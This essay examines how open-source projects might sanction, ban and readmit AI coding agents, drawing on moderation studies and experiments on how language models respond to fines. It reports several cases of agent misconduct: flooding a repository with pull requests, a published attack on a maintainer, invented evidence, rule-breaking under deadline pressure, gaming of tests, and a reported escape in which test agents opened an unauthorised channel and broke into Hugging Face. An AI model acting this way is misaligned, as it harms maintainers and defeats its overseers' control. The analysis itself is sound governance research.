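The manifest doesn't block anything by itself. A project has to connect it to automated checks and to settings that prevent merging until those checks pass. Gao and colleagues also accept that contributors can ignore the rules or invent evidence, and they rely on other tools to prevent this, such as signed commits and identity checks. An autonomous agent could fill in the confirmation as easily as any other field.

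Matplotlib's dispute shows how much the package's usefulness depends on its content. The agent's change affected the library's main code, so the prototype would have rated it high risk and could have required a statement of known limitations. But the agent had published an incorrect rule about when the change was safe, and it might have repeated that rule in the package, though a reviewer would at least have found the claim in one place.

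Gao and colleagues examined 50 GitHub repositories and found instruction files for agents in 29. Only two had any rule about the evidence required for AI-made or high-risk changes. None had a single arrangement that covered risk, evidence, responsibility and review together. They chose the repositories for variety, so these figures don't show how common such rules are elsewhere.

Fifteen people then did a set of review tasks with AI tools. With the manifest's materials, 37 of 38 reviews matched the project's own risk level for the change. With ordinary materials, 15 of 37 did. The difference is large but unsurprising, because the manifest's materials included a risk summary and the ordinary ones didn't include the project's definitions. The test shows that reviewers can use the information, but it didn't measure maintainers' workload or show whether reviewers found more faults in the code.

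Another 15 people prepared evidence packages for 45 tasks with an agent's help. All 45 final packages stated the risk level, the required reviews and the contributor's confirmation correctly, and 41 also passed a strict format check. Only the fields for the package's stage and the person's confirmation changed between the draft and the final version. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that contributors and maintainers kept to their separate roles. But it also means that nobody corrected the evidence in any of the drafts, including the four with format errors. The participants may have read everything and found it good enough, or approved it without reading closely.

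Gao and colleagues have tested the manifest only in a controlled setting, not in a working project, where a contributor with forty changes to submit would be under more pressure to confirm them quickly.

The manifest has no sanctions or reputation scores, so an agent that has lied in twelve packages gets the same treatment as a new one. The manifest's risk zones could still define a limited role for agents. A project might let an agent change documentation without a person's confirmation, and let it edit tests after 20 accepted changes. Software can enforce these limits by checking which files changed, without assessing the agent's motives.

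### Whether the designs offer more than punishment

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that sanctions are only one part of a workable institution. They count open-source code among the resources agents now share, and argue that well-behaved agents can still damage such a resource together. They want researchers to study what makes a sanction understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and they don't conclude that agents need more punishment.

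To understand a sanction, an operator needs to know what went wrong. Reviewers in Johnson's protocol must support each vote with a reason from a fixed list, such as "unsourced". From that reason, the operator of the agent with false citations can learn roughly what the problem is, but not which citation failed. The manifest's report on missing evidence is more specific and arrives before anyone sanctions the agent.

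Legitimacy is harder to transfer from a knowledge base to a volunteer project. Johnson lets agents decide most questions among themselves, which in a volunteer project would take decisions away from the people who have to maintain the code. Gao and colleagues let the maintainers decide every merge. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise think that as long as people bear the consequences, they should have a say in the values built into these institutions.

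The position paper also warns of punishment cascades, in which one penalty leads to others. A rule in Johnson's simulation could cause them. If agents retract an entry after a dispute, everyone who approved it loses reputation. With five reviewers per entry, twelve false citations could lead to up to 60 penalties for agents that didn't write them. The rule encourages careful checking, but it could also teach reviewers to reject anything doubtful or stop reviewing.

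Törnberg's credits are easier to reverse than Johnson's bans. An operator who loses credits for a poor review can earn them back with good ones, and other people benefit from that work. Johnson's suspended agent could earn its return in a similar way. Administrators could send it 20 entries, five of them with invented sources, and lift the suspension if it finds all five and flags none of the others. Software could grade the answers, so the test would take little of reviewers' time.

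Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose varying such ways for suspended agents to return, across different models and tasks, but they report no experiments. Researchers could suspend two groups of identical agents, offer the citation test to one group, and count the false citations in both groups after they return. The researchers would have to count false citations in ordinary entries, because an agent that finds five planted errors in a test may still not check its own sources afterward.

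## Whether repair can replace exclusion: evidence from people and from agents

An agent that passes a citation test after a suspension has shown that it can find errors, but its own false citations may still be in the knowledge base. Restorative justice requires more than passing a test, because the wrongdoer has to acknowledge the harm, repair it and change. *Addressing interpersonal harm in online gaming communities* (2022) contrasts this with ordinary content moderation, which removes unwanted material and punishes people in proportion to the offence. A restorative process also tries to meet the needs of the people harmed.

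For the agent that opened forty pull requests overnight, acknowledgement could be a note from its operator admitting that nobody had read them. Repair would mean closing the duplicates and answering any questions reviewers had already asked. Change would mean that the agent later submits working pull requests, one at a time. Maintainers can check the repair in minutes but need weeks to see a change. The acknowledgement is worth little by itself because a model can write one in seconds, as MJ Rathbun's model did.

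Researchers who favour repair recommend it only for some cases. The gaming study recommends adding restorative practices to existing moderation instead of replacing it, and considering what victims and offenders want in each case. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (2025), which examines the tool ApoloBot, also warns that no single approach to repair suits every harm. A maintainer whom an agent has publicly attacked may reasonably want no further contact with it.

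### An experiment on discussing penalties

In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) ran a laboratory test of guidance based on Ostrom's work with 288 American undergraduates in 72 groups of four. Each group shared an on-screen field of 169 tokens, worth two cents each, for nine four-minute rounds. Tokens spread into neighbouring empty squares, faster where they were dense, but nothing grew back if the players took every token. A group that waited before harvesting could collect about 548 tokens in a round, while a group that harvested them at once got about 232.

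In some rounds the players could chat. In some they could also fine each other, paying one token to take two from somebody else. The groups started with one of three forms of failed enforcement:

- Lax enforcement: players could chat and impose fines from the start, but had no experience that would make them want to use the fines.
- No enforcement: players could do neither for three rounds.
- Abusive enforcement: players could fine each other for three rounds but couldn't discuss why.

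Every group had three rounds with both chat and fines, either at the start or after the first three rounds. Half of the treatments added written guidance for those rounds. It told players to discuss whether, how and why to use fines, and to give the person who imposed a fine and the person who paid it an equal chance to explain themselves. It also told them to listen, stay civil and try to settle disputes.

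The table gives the median number of tokens that groups collected per round while they could chat, after subtracting the cost of fines.

| How the group started | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lax enforcement | 346.33 | 374.33 |
| No enforcement | 361.67 | 395.17 |
| Abusive enforcement | 351.67 | 420.50 |
| All groups | 348.00 | 397.67 |

Guided groups therefore collected about 14% more overall, and the groups that had started with unexplained fines gained the most. Harvests stayed about the same over the next three rounds in groups that could no longer chat or impose fines.

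Guidance on "restorative justice" made groups more willing to set up penalties. Among guided groups, 51% agreed on some system of fines, compared with 14% of the others. The groups that did best agreed to fine rule-breakers jointly, which cost each player less and made retaliation harder. Almost half of the unguided groups that had started with abusive fines never reached any agreement about fines, even one not to use them.

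DeCaro and colleagues compared guided and unguided discussion of penalties, so their experiment did not test whether readmitting an offender works better than a ban. No group could expel anyone, and a player who broke an agreement returned automatically in the next round without having to apologise or do extra work. The guidance combined several instructions, and simply telling players to think about fines may have produced much of the gain. Additional groups told to discuss fines, without being told to hear both sides, would have separated the effects of these two instructions.

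The students also made the rules together and had the same three partners for two hours. In a software project, the closest equivalent is the maintainers and regular contributors who agree on when to penalise somebody. The experiment gives them some reason to discuss that before the next dispute, but it provides much less evidence about an outside agent that had no part in making the rules.

### What people do after a block or a removal

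Temporary blocks on Wikipedia come closer to restoration, because the editor can return when the block ends. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 editors after their first such block, for offences such as personal attacks and edit wars. Within six months, administrators had blocked 38.5% of them again, and 30% had stopped taking part in discussions. (The paper's introduction puts reoffending at 18% of established members. The higher figure comes from its detailed analysis.)

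Editors given longer blocks were no less likely to reoffend, but they were more likely to leave. After a block of more than a day, 30% of editors left within a month, compared with 24% after a shorter one. Editors who apologised reoffended less often, as did those whose blocks an administrator had shortened, though typically by only 22 hours. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that whether a person considers the penalty fair matters more than its length.

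That may be right, but administrators usually shorten a block because the editor has accepted responsibility and persuaded them that the misconduct won't happen again. If they judge people well, they are choosing editors who would have reformed anyway. The study found similar results when it compared editors of similar age and activity, but it couldn't compare their sincerity, and it claims only a correlation.

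The choice of which editors to study matters even more for agents. The study left out anyone with less than a month's activity or fewer than eight comments. It also left out accounts first blocked for something like spam or vandalism, on the grounds that people who create accounts in bad faith have no reason to reform. The findings are therefore about people who had already become part of Wikipedia and wanted to stay. TomWikiAssist's account would have been too new to qualify.

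A milder response than exclusion is to remove the contribution, explain what was wrong and let the person keep posting. According to UF Warrington College of Business, Liangfei Qiu and a co-author studied about 10,000 users of the discussion site Reddit and found that those whose posts moderators had removed later broke fewer rules and wrote better posts. The association was stronger when users received an explanation.

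Explanations take time to write, so it would help if software could send them. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million removal notices on Reddit and found higher compliance after notices from bots than after notices from moderators. But the study counted users as compliant if they neither sharply reduced their posting nor had unusually many later posts removed. Most users in every group had no later removals, so the groups differed mainly in who kept posting. Moderators may also handle the harder cases themselves. The study still gives projects some reassurance that an automatic explanation needn't drive people away.

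Guidance can also appear before somebody posts. In an experiment described in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Reddit's automatic filter removed 34.9% fewer posts when users received such guidance, and users reported fewer too. Human moderators, however, removed about as many as before. The paper suggests that some users gave up on posts that broke the rules, while others changed the wording just enough to get past the filter. AutoGPT's template for pull requests likewise left people to judge whether the code belonged in the project.

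### Whether agents answer criticism

To repair harm, an agent first has to return to the discussion where someone pointed it out. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, measured how often agents did this on Moltbook, the social network where TomWikiAssist had warned other agents. They collected three weeks of posts from January and February 2026 and matched five Moltbook communities with five human ones on Reddit, pairing, for example, the two sites' philosophy forums. The Reddit comments came from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them.

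Software searched replies for phrases that challenge an earlier comment, such as "source?" or "that's wrong". It counted a repair if the challenged author replied directly with a phrase like "to clarify", "my mistake" or "fair point". This method misses repairs phrased differently, so the researchers also had two language models check the exchanges for any substantive repair, including new evidence or a partial concession.

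| After a challenge | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone replied to it | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| The challenged author returned | 1.2% | 40.9% |
| The author replied with a repair phrase | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 found a substantive repair | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a substantive repair | 1.5% | 22.2% |

The last two rows include repairs by other participants. When the researchers counted only cases in which the challenged author returned and made the repair, GPT-5.4 found four among 1,005 Moltbook challenges (0.4%), compared with 34.4% of a Reddit sample.

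Some of the Moltbook "challenges" weren't challenges. GPT-5.4 checked a sample and agreed with the software on only 22% of them, compared with 66% on Reddit. If the 22% holds for all 1,005 Moltbook challenges, only about 220 were real. The roughly 24 repairs that GPT-5.4 found would then be at most 11% of the real challenges, compared with at most 72% on Reddit after the same correction. The correction makes the gap smaller, but it is still large.

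Agents that did return often wrote something useful. In a sample of 100 clearer challenges, the author replied in eight, and both models judged four of those replies to be substantive. Others were generic acknowledgements, jokes or self-promotion.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test to examine why so few agents returned. They gave four models the same challenges and varied whether the model could see the criticism, whether the software notified it of a reply, and whether it could take more than one turn. GPT-5.4 used a repair phrase in 40.9% of cases when it saw the criticism and 7.8% when it didn't. An uncritical comment of the same length had no such effect. Notification alone had a smaller effect, and it slightly reduced one model's use of repair phrases. Much of the silence on Moltbook may therefore come from software that never passed the criticism to the model.

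The comparison can't separate the agents' behaviour from the site's design. Moltbook was new, and most of its comments replied to the original post instead of to each other. Newness alone doesn't explain the gap, which persisted when the researchers used only the first six months of each Reddit community. But they studied only one site for agents, and they measured only what agents wrote in the same discussion, so an agent that wrote "fair point" and repeated the mistake the next day would count as having made a repair.

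A maintainer can check whether criticism reaches a particular agent by asking one specific question on its first pull request, which takes a minute. A relevant answer suggests that the agent's software passes on comments. If nobody answers within a few days, an offer of a restorative role would probably go unanswered too.

### A restorative path for a disruptive coding agent

The following path is an illustration for the agent with forty pull requests. None of the projects described so far uses it, and the numbers are invented.

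The project first blocks the agent. To apply for its return, the operator identifies their own account, explains what went wrong and closes the unwanted requests. The agent can then work through three steps. Its work determines how soon it returns, unlike on Johnson's ladder of sanctions.

| Step | What the agent may do | It moves up after | It moves down after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce bugs | Post scripts that trigger bugs from a list the maintainers choose, up to five a week | Ten working scripts, and correct answers on two reports known to be mistaken | Two faulty scripts, which lead to a month's pause |
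| Propose tests | Write tests in a separate copy of the code, for bugs already fixed | Ten tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one | Two tests that don't, which return it to reproducing bugs |
| Submit changes | Have one pull request open at a time, of up to 50 lines, on an assigned issue | Five merged changes in a row, which give it an ordinary contributor's limits | Two careless changes or a week without answering a question, which return it to writing tests |

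In the first step, automated checks run each script on an isolated machine, since nobody should run a stranger's code on their own machine. A person must then confirm that the script triggers the reported bug rather than another error, which takes two minutes per report, or 24 minutes for all twelve. The two mistaken reports are included because an agent trying to succeed might "reproduce" a bug that doesn't exist.

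Software can run the proposed tests on both versions of the code, but an agent could pass this check by testing the version number instead of the bug. So a maintainer also reads three of the ten tests, which takes five minutes each. The five pull requests take half an hour each. The whole path takes a little over three hours of maintainers' time if everything goes well, and most of that time comes at the end, when the agent already has a record.

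A second burst of requests, a hidden account or an attack on a person ends the agent's path back and leaves the ban in place. If the operator changes the model or its instructions, they must report the change, and the agent must repeat its current step because its record comes from the old configuration. Maintainers can't verify these reports, but the limits on what the agent may submit protect them whether or not its motives persist between sessions.

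An agent that asks permission before submitting anything should be given an easier start, perhaps with the tests. Otherwise an operator would lose little by making forty submissions first and asking permission afterwards.

### When a second chance pays

A project benefits from offering a restorative role when

*p* × *V* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the contributor succeeds, *V* is the value of their later work, *C* is the effort of supervising them, and *H* is the harm if they fail. The last term is the expected harm of failure. *V*, *C* and *H* are easiest to measure in hours of maintainers' time. The comparison is with a ban, which takes almost no time and leads to no further work from the contributor.

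A human newcomer who submitted careless AI-written patches might need six hours of coaching. Suppose one in four such people stays and later does work worth 40 hours, while each failed attempt wastes another two hours.

The agent needs three hours of supervision. If it succeeds, it then makes 20 changes. Each takes half an hour to review but would have taken a maintainer an hour to write, so the agent saves ten hours. If it fails, cleaning up takes four hours. Its chance of success is 60% if the operator answers messages and fixes the configuration, but 20% if nobody can reach the operator.

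| Contributor | Chance of success | Expected value | Supervision and expected harm | Result | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human newcomer | 25% | 10 hours | 7.5 hours | Gain of 2.5 hours | 19% |
| Agent with a reachable operator | 60% | 6 hours | 4.6 hours | Gain of 1.4 hours | 50% |
| Agent with an unreachable operator | 20% | 2 hours | 6.2 hours | Loss of 4.2 hours | 50% |

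The final column comes from rearranging the rule to *p* > (*C* + *H*) / (*V* + *H*). The newcomer is worth helping even with a much lower chance of success, because one success brings the project 40 hours of work. The agent takes less supervision but needs a higher chance of success, which it probably has only if a person is maintaining it.

No study gives a value of *p* for agents. As a rough human comparison, 61.5% of the blocked established editors in the Wikipedia data were not blocked again within six months, but some of them had left Wikipedia.

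The value of the agent's later work is just as uncertain. If the project rejects one change for every change it merges, and each rejection takes maintainers half an hour, the 20 rejections use up the ten hours that the merged changes saved. *V* is then zero, and the path can't be worthwhile however likely the agent is to complete it. To measure *V*, maintainers would have to keep counting rejected changes after the agent regains its permissions.

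Rare, severe harm also changes the result. If failure meant a hidden backdoor that took 1,000 hours to deal with, the agent's chance of success would have to exceed 99.3%. A restored agent should therefore not get permission to publish releases or edit login code just because it completed a path designed for small changes.

### What restoration saves and what it takes from reviewers

The path lets a project keep useful work that a permanent ban would discard. It also gives an operator a reason to disclose that they are running an agent, as a small approved task on Wikipedia would. However, an operator who wants to submit forty changes immediately will still prefer to hide the agent.

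However, a ban exists to protect reviewers' time, and the path uses some of that time on the contributor who wasted it. The three hours could go to a newcomer instead. In the table, each hour spent supervising the newcomer yields a gain of about 25 minutes, compared with about 28 for the agent with a reachable operator, but the figures are too rough for that difference to mean anything. A newcomer might also become a reviewer, so a project short of reviewers should probably help the newcomer first.

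In most cases there may be little useful work to save. Maintainers used almost none of the flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, and many of the people who sent them may have had no interest in returning. Those who never applied to return would add no work for the project. For those who did, the project would need a firm limit, such as supervising one agent at a time for no more than three hours a month. Bans on other agents would stay in force while that one was under supervision.

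Setting up the scripts and the isolated machine also takes time. If that needs 20 hours and each agent brings an average gain of 1.4 hours, the project must put 15 agents through the path to break even. A library with two maintainers may never see 15 operators who answer their messages, so a plain ban is the better choice for it. A foundation that hosts dozens of projects could build the checks once and run the first two steps for all of them. Each project would then supervise only agents that had already produced working scripts and tests.

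## What a sanction can act on when an agent has no stable motives

Limits placed on an agent when it returns from a ban restrict what it can do, whether or not it cares about having lost access. But a ban can deter further breaches only if someone cares about the loss of access, and that may have to be the operator.

### What deterrence needs

A penalty can deter a breach only under four conditions:

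- Knowledge: whoever decides whether to break the rule knows about the penalty at that moment.
- Preference: they would rather avoid the penalty than gain what the breach offers.
- Anticipation: they connect the act with the penalty before acting.
- Continuity: the same decision-maker, with the same preferences, faces the next choice.

A programmer who loses access to a project for a month normally meets all four. Agents meet them only in part.

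| Condition | Stateless agent | Agent with a memory file | Agent whose operator changes its model or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Only if its input contains a notice | Yes, if the software loads the note | Yes, if the note survives the change |
| Preference | Depends on the model and instructions | Depends on the model and instructions | May change overnight |
| Anticipation | Possible within a session | Possible across sessions | Possible, but the new version may give the note less weight |
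| Continuity | Same model and instructions, no shared history | Yes, until someone edits the file | No |

Suppose a project blocks the agent that opened forty pull requests, and its operator restarts it the next day under another account. If the agent is stateless, nothing in its input mentions the block, so it has no reason to act differently. The project can partly make up for this by warning in its guide that a burst of requests leads to a block. If the agent's software loads the guide, the agent has the information without having to remember the earlier block. The status query in Johnson's knowledge base works the same way.

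An agent with a memory file can keep a note that it lost access for sending too many requests. The model may give that note little weight, because it reads the note alongside everything else, perhaps including an instruction to fix as many bugs as possible. In an OpenClaw group chat, the model won't see the note.

A change of model or instructions breaks the continuity between the agent that was sanctioned and the one that runs afterward. TomWikiAssist's operator seems to have changed the agent's code during the dispute with Wikipedia's editors, so the version that read their later messages may have differed from the one they blocked.

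### What persists and which sanction reaches it

A block affects only one of the parts that make up an agent.

| What persists | Who can change it | Sanction that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers set in training) | The company that trains the model, or anyone who retrains an open one | A penalty during training |
| Instructions | The operator, and in some software the agent | A correction that the project requires before readmission |
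| Memory | The operator, and in some software the agent | A recorded warning, which the operator can delete |
| Account | The platform and the operator | A rate limit, lost permissions or a block |
| Operator | Nobody, though an operator can hide behind a new name | Lost standing, refusal of their other agents, or a legal claim |

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes three kinds of AI equivalents to the penalties that governments impose on cartels, such as fines and exclusion from public contracts. Score penalties lower a learning agent's reward or its reputation on a platform. Capability sanctions take away tools, shared memory or communication channels. Participation sanctions first confine an agent to low-value work under closer scrutiny, then suspend it, and finally exclude it permanently.

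A code project can impose the last two kinds itself. Score penalties can be very effective, but mainly on agents that are still learning. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Without a penalty, the programs reliably learned to collude on high prices. The researchers then changed the learning rule to penalize a program whenever it priced above the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

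The penalty directly changed the numbers from which the programs chose their next price, so it could work without their fearing it. Blocking a coding agent, however, changes nothing in its model. The company behind the model might one day train it on records of the dispute, but the project can't control that.

One obstacle Idowu and colleagues see is that it is extremely hard to tell which weights or training episodes produced a bad outcome, so an organisation may be penalised for behaviour it never programmed. Similarly, maintainers can see which account sent a pull request, but not whether the fault lies in the model, the instructions or a message from the operator.

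An agent's identity is also easy to change. A developer whose "Model A" has been penalised could alter 1% of its parameters and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues leave open how much has to change before it counts as a new agent. An operator on GitHub can escape a penalty more easily, by keeping the same agent and opening another account. If a project knows who the operator is, it can attach the record to the operator and avoid having to define a new agent.

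Harsh sanctions can discourage useful cooperation. If a project penalised agents for every mistaken comment, a cautious operator might turn off commenting, and the project would also lose any good bug reports.

### Whether models have stable preferences

Researchers disagree about whether agents lack stable motives. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models have coherent preferences, so that, for example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For a ban to work, the model would also have to dislike losing access to a project, and keep disliking it after its operator rewrote its instructions.

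*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how models respond to penalties. Twelve models each played a company's purchasing assistant and chose one of five printer toner suppliers. The instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400.

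The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, and ran each version 25 times. The small fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit. Even if it were certain, that fine would only cancel the saving. The large fine was $7,200 with a "likely" audit, so obeying was cheaper if the chance of a fine was above one in three. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

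| Model | Firm rule, no fine mentioned | Firm rule, small fine | Rule stated as a fact, no fine mentioned | Rule described as optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 79% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |

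Cost seems to explain only part of Gemini's compliance. With a firm rule, compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the instructions mentioned the small fine, and the large fine restored it to 100%, which is consistent with a calculation of cost. When the instructions described the rule as optional, the same large fine produced only 18% compliance, although obeying was still cheaper if an audit was likely.

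Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine to the finding of a daycare study, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price. Their claim that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in every model is too strong, because five of the twelve models stayed at 100% when the rule was firm and the fine small. With only 25 runs per version, small differences in the table also mean little.

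The company would have paid the fine in this experiment. The models were therefore responding to their employer's costs, and the results don't show that any of them wanted to avoid punishment for its own sake. The operator also bears the loss of a GitHub account. A model could consider that loss if its instructions said that the operator valued the account, even if the model had no attachment to it.

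Other context mattered as much as the fine. With the rule stated as a fact and the small fine in place, Grok complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when the instructions added that another company had been fined. Publishing bans, as Ghostty does, might therefore influence some agents if their software shows the model the news. But under the same wording and fine, a user's urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less, including that of GPT-OSS, which had seemed to treat the rule as binding.

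In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) separated changes of form from changes of content. He ran twelve open models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card, through several economic games. In one game, each of two players gains by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed, a change only of form, cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

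The models were rarely this sensitive to form. Presenting the same information in another form made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, such as by assigning a new persona or asking for step-by-step reasoning, did so in 56 of 111. A self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in two models.

These results don't rule out stable preferences, since many of the models' choices stayed the same when the format changed. But they suggest studying the preferences of each model and its instructions as a unit, because changing the instructions can reverse the model's choices. Some combinations of model and instructions will respond to a threatened ban and others won't, and a maintainer can't tell from the account name which kind an agent is.

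### When agents can punish one another

Economists study punishment with a public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. The group receives 1.6 tokens in total, but the player who contributed the token loses 0.6, so a selfish player keeps everything. In some versions, players can then spend a token to take three away from someone else. Among people, this option usually raises contributions.

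Bin Tareaf found the opposite in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison. Their final-round contributions fell when agents could punish, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Two versions of Qwen3 never punished anybody, and their contributions didn't change.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, offers a possible reason. He ran the game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Punishment lowered final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised them by about 12 in the human studies he used. In three of the sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, and losing tokens after contributing gives a player little reason to contribute again.

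The largest model did tend to punish low contributors, but its contributions still didn't rise. Teo warns that the pattern of who received punishment was unstable, and that his software counted any answer it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish. The paper is also a draft by one researcher and tests only one family of models. Its result agrees with Bin Tareaf's, but both studies used fairly small models.

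*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which seven copies of a model chose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that allowed neither. Each group's shared pot grew by 60% and was split equally among its members. If all seven joined the same group and contributed their 20 tokens, each received 32. A player who kept the 20 tokens while the other six contributed everything would end up with about 47.4.

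If each of the other six players had spent one token on punishment, the free rider would have lost 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 gained by keeping the money. Each player received 20 extra tokens a round for rewards and punishments. But every model tested used rewards more than punishments, while people in the comparison study did the opposite.

The results differed greatly between models. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and almost always chose the group with sanctions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, contributed 5.4 and chose that group 28% of the time. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 while using almost no punishment.

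Because the agents chose their own groups, the experiment can't show how much the sanctions themselves changed behaviour. Cooperative agents may have preferred the group with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025, and several of the reasoning models have since been replaced, so the finding that reasoning reduced cooperation may not hold for current models.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards for a group's results. Without a punishment stage, its average contributions reached 81% of the endowment at step 100 of training but fell to 31% by step 150. With one, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Some models can therefore cooperate much more when punishment is available, but one family of models trained in an unusual way is a narrow basis for expecting this of coding agents.

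Agents may also prefer to leave enforcement to someone else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs across three simulated settings. They proposed many penalties, all to be applied by an overseer or the simulation, and never proposed that agents pay to punish each other. Open-source projects already work this way, with maintainers deciding on penalties and software applying them, so the weak results for agents that punish each other matter less for these projects than for a knowledge base run entirely by agents.

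A larger gap between these games and a repository is that Bin Tareaf, Teo, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues all gave their agents a record of earlier rounds, which a stateless agent would not have. A closer test would penalise a coding agent in one session, then count its breaches in a new session started with or without a note about the penalty.

### Repair as a change of configuration

Repairing an agent may mean changing the part of its configuration that led to the breach. On Moltbook, for instance, criticism may often not have reached the model. The remedy there would be to connect the agent's notifications, since an apology would leave the fault in place.

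If the instructions are at fault, the operator can rewrite them, but this works much better for some models than others. Okamoto and colleagues added an instruction to obey all applicable laws "regardless of user request", then had users press the agent in nine ways, such as claiming a manager's approval. At the two lowest levels of enforcement, the instruction raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points on average and GLM's by only 7. The operator of an agent that uses GLM would probably have to change the model or have other software check its actions.

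An operator could remove the boastful persona from the agent that attacked Matplotlib's maintainer and require approval before it posts anything about a named person. The approval step is more dependable if the software enforces it, because it works even if the model writes another attack.

An operator can test a repair without using the maintainers' time by putting the agent back in the situation where it failed and running it repeatedly. Twenty-five clean runs would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent that still fails 11% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing all 25. An agent that fails about 3% of the time has the same chance of passing 100. The runs should also vary the wording and include an urgent deadline, because every model in the purchasing experiment failed when given one.

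The project would still have to trust the operator's report or repeat some of the tests itself. It could ask the operator to record the model, instructions and permissions used, and to rerun the tests after any of these change.

### Making the operator answer

An operator can meet all four conditions of deterrence even if the agent meets none. A person remembers a ban, may want to avoid another, can foresee one, and will probably still be running agents next month. Törnberg therefore argues that identifiable people or organisations must be accountable, supported by records of what their agents did and which models they used.

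*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an operator has a weak defence in saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions, so an operator ought to expect that kind of harm even without foreseeing its exact form. The paper also cites a 2024 Canadian case that Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It is much less certain that a court would rule the same way in a case about a volunteer's agent and an insulting blog post.

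Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Existing technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a service. AULA would also establish who is legally responsible for it. An independent registry would list the agent and link it to at least one legal person (a human being or an organisation). A machine-readable legal document, cryptographically linked to the agent, would set out what the agent may do. While the agent was running, software would check its acts against that document and the law in force at the time. The design includes a way to revoke the agent's authority, which the paper calls a legal kill switch.

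A code project could use such a system for graduated sanctions. Suppose a registered agent has authority to submit changes anywhere in a repository and sends a burst of careless ones. The project could require that its authority be limited to documentation until the operator fixes the fault and shows test results, and then restore the rest. If the operator replaced the model, the restriction would remain, because the record belongs to the operator.

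This would make it harder to escape a penalty, but not impossible. A company is also a legal person, so someone with enough money could form a new one and start again. Blycha and colleagues say that participants outside the framework are one of its limits, and they leave its threat model and practical testing as open questions. They designed it mainly for organisations that deploy agents at scale. A student with one agent might find registration too much trouble, and a volunteer project would need software to check the registry.

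A penalty on operators also gives them a reason to hide breaches. Competition authorities counter this by offering leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. A project could similarly let operators keep their standing if they report a faulty agent and withdraw its work before a maintainer finds the problem. It would have to limit how often an operator could do this, because otherwise a careless one could report each batch of faulty work after submitting it, without ever losing standing.

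### Anonymous operators and agents that disobey

The person who ran MJ Rathbun never gave a name, so Matplotlib had nobody to threaten with a legal claim or a loss of reputation. But maintainers can still influence some anonymous operators. One who answers messages under a pseudonym can correct the agent's configuration, and one who has spent months building up an account would lose that work if it were blocked. Maintainers have the least influence over an operator who uses a new account and never replies. In that case, they can only restrict or block the account.

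A project could limit agents with anonymous operators to one open pull request at a time and require a working contact before allowing more. Before granting wider permissions, it could ask for proof that a registry knows the operator's identity, without asking for the name. Operators who want to stay completely anonymous could still contribute one pull request at a time. These rules would not stop an operator from submitting an agent's work as their own.

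When agents act against their operator's wishes, the penalty falls on someone who didn't choose the breach. Törnberg describes an extreme case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the system that was evaluating them.

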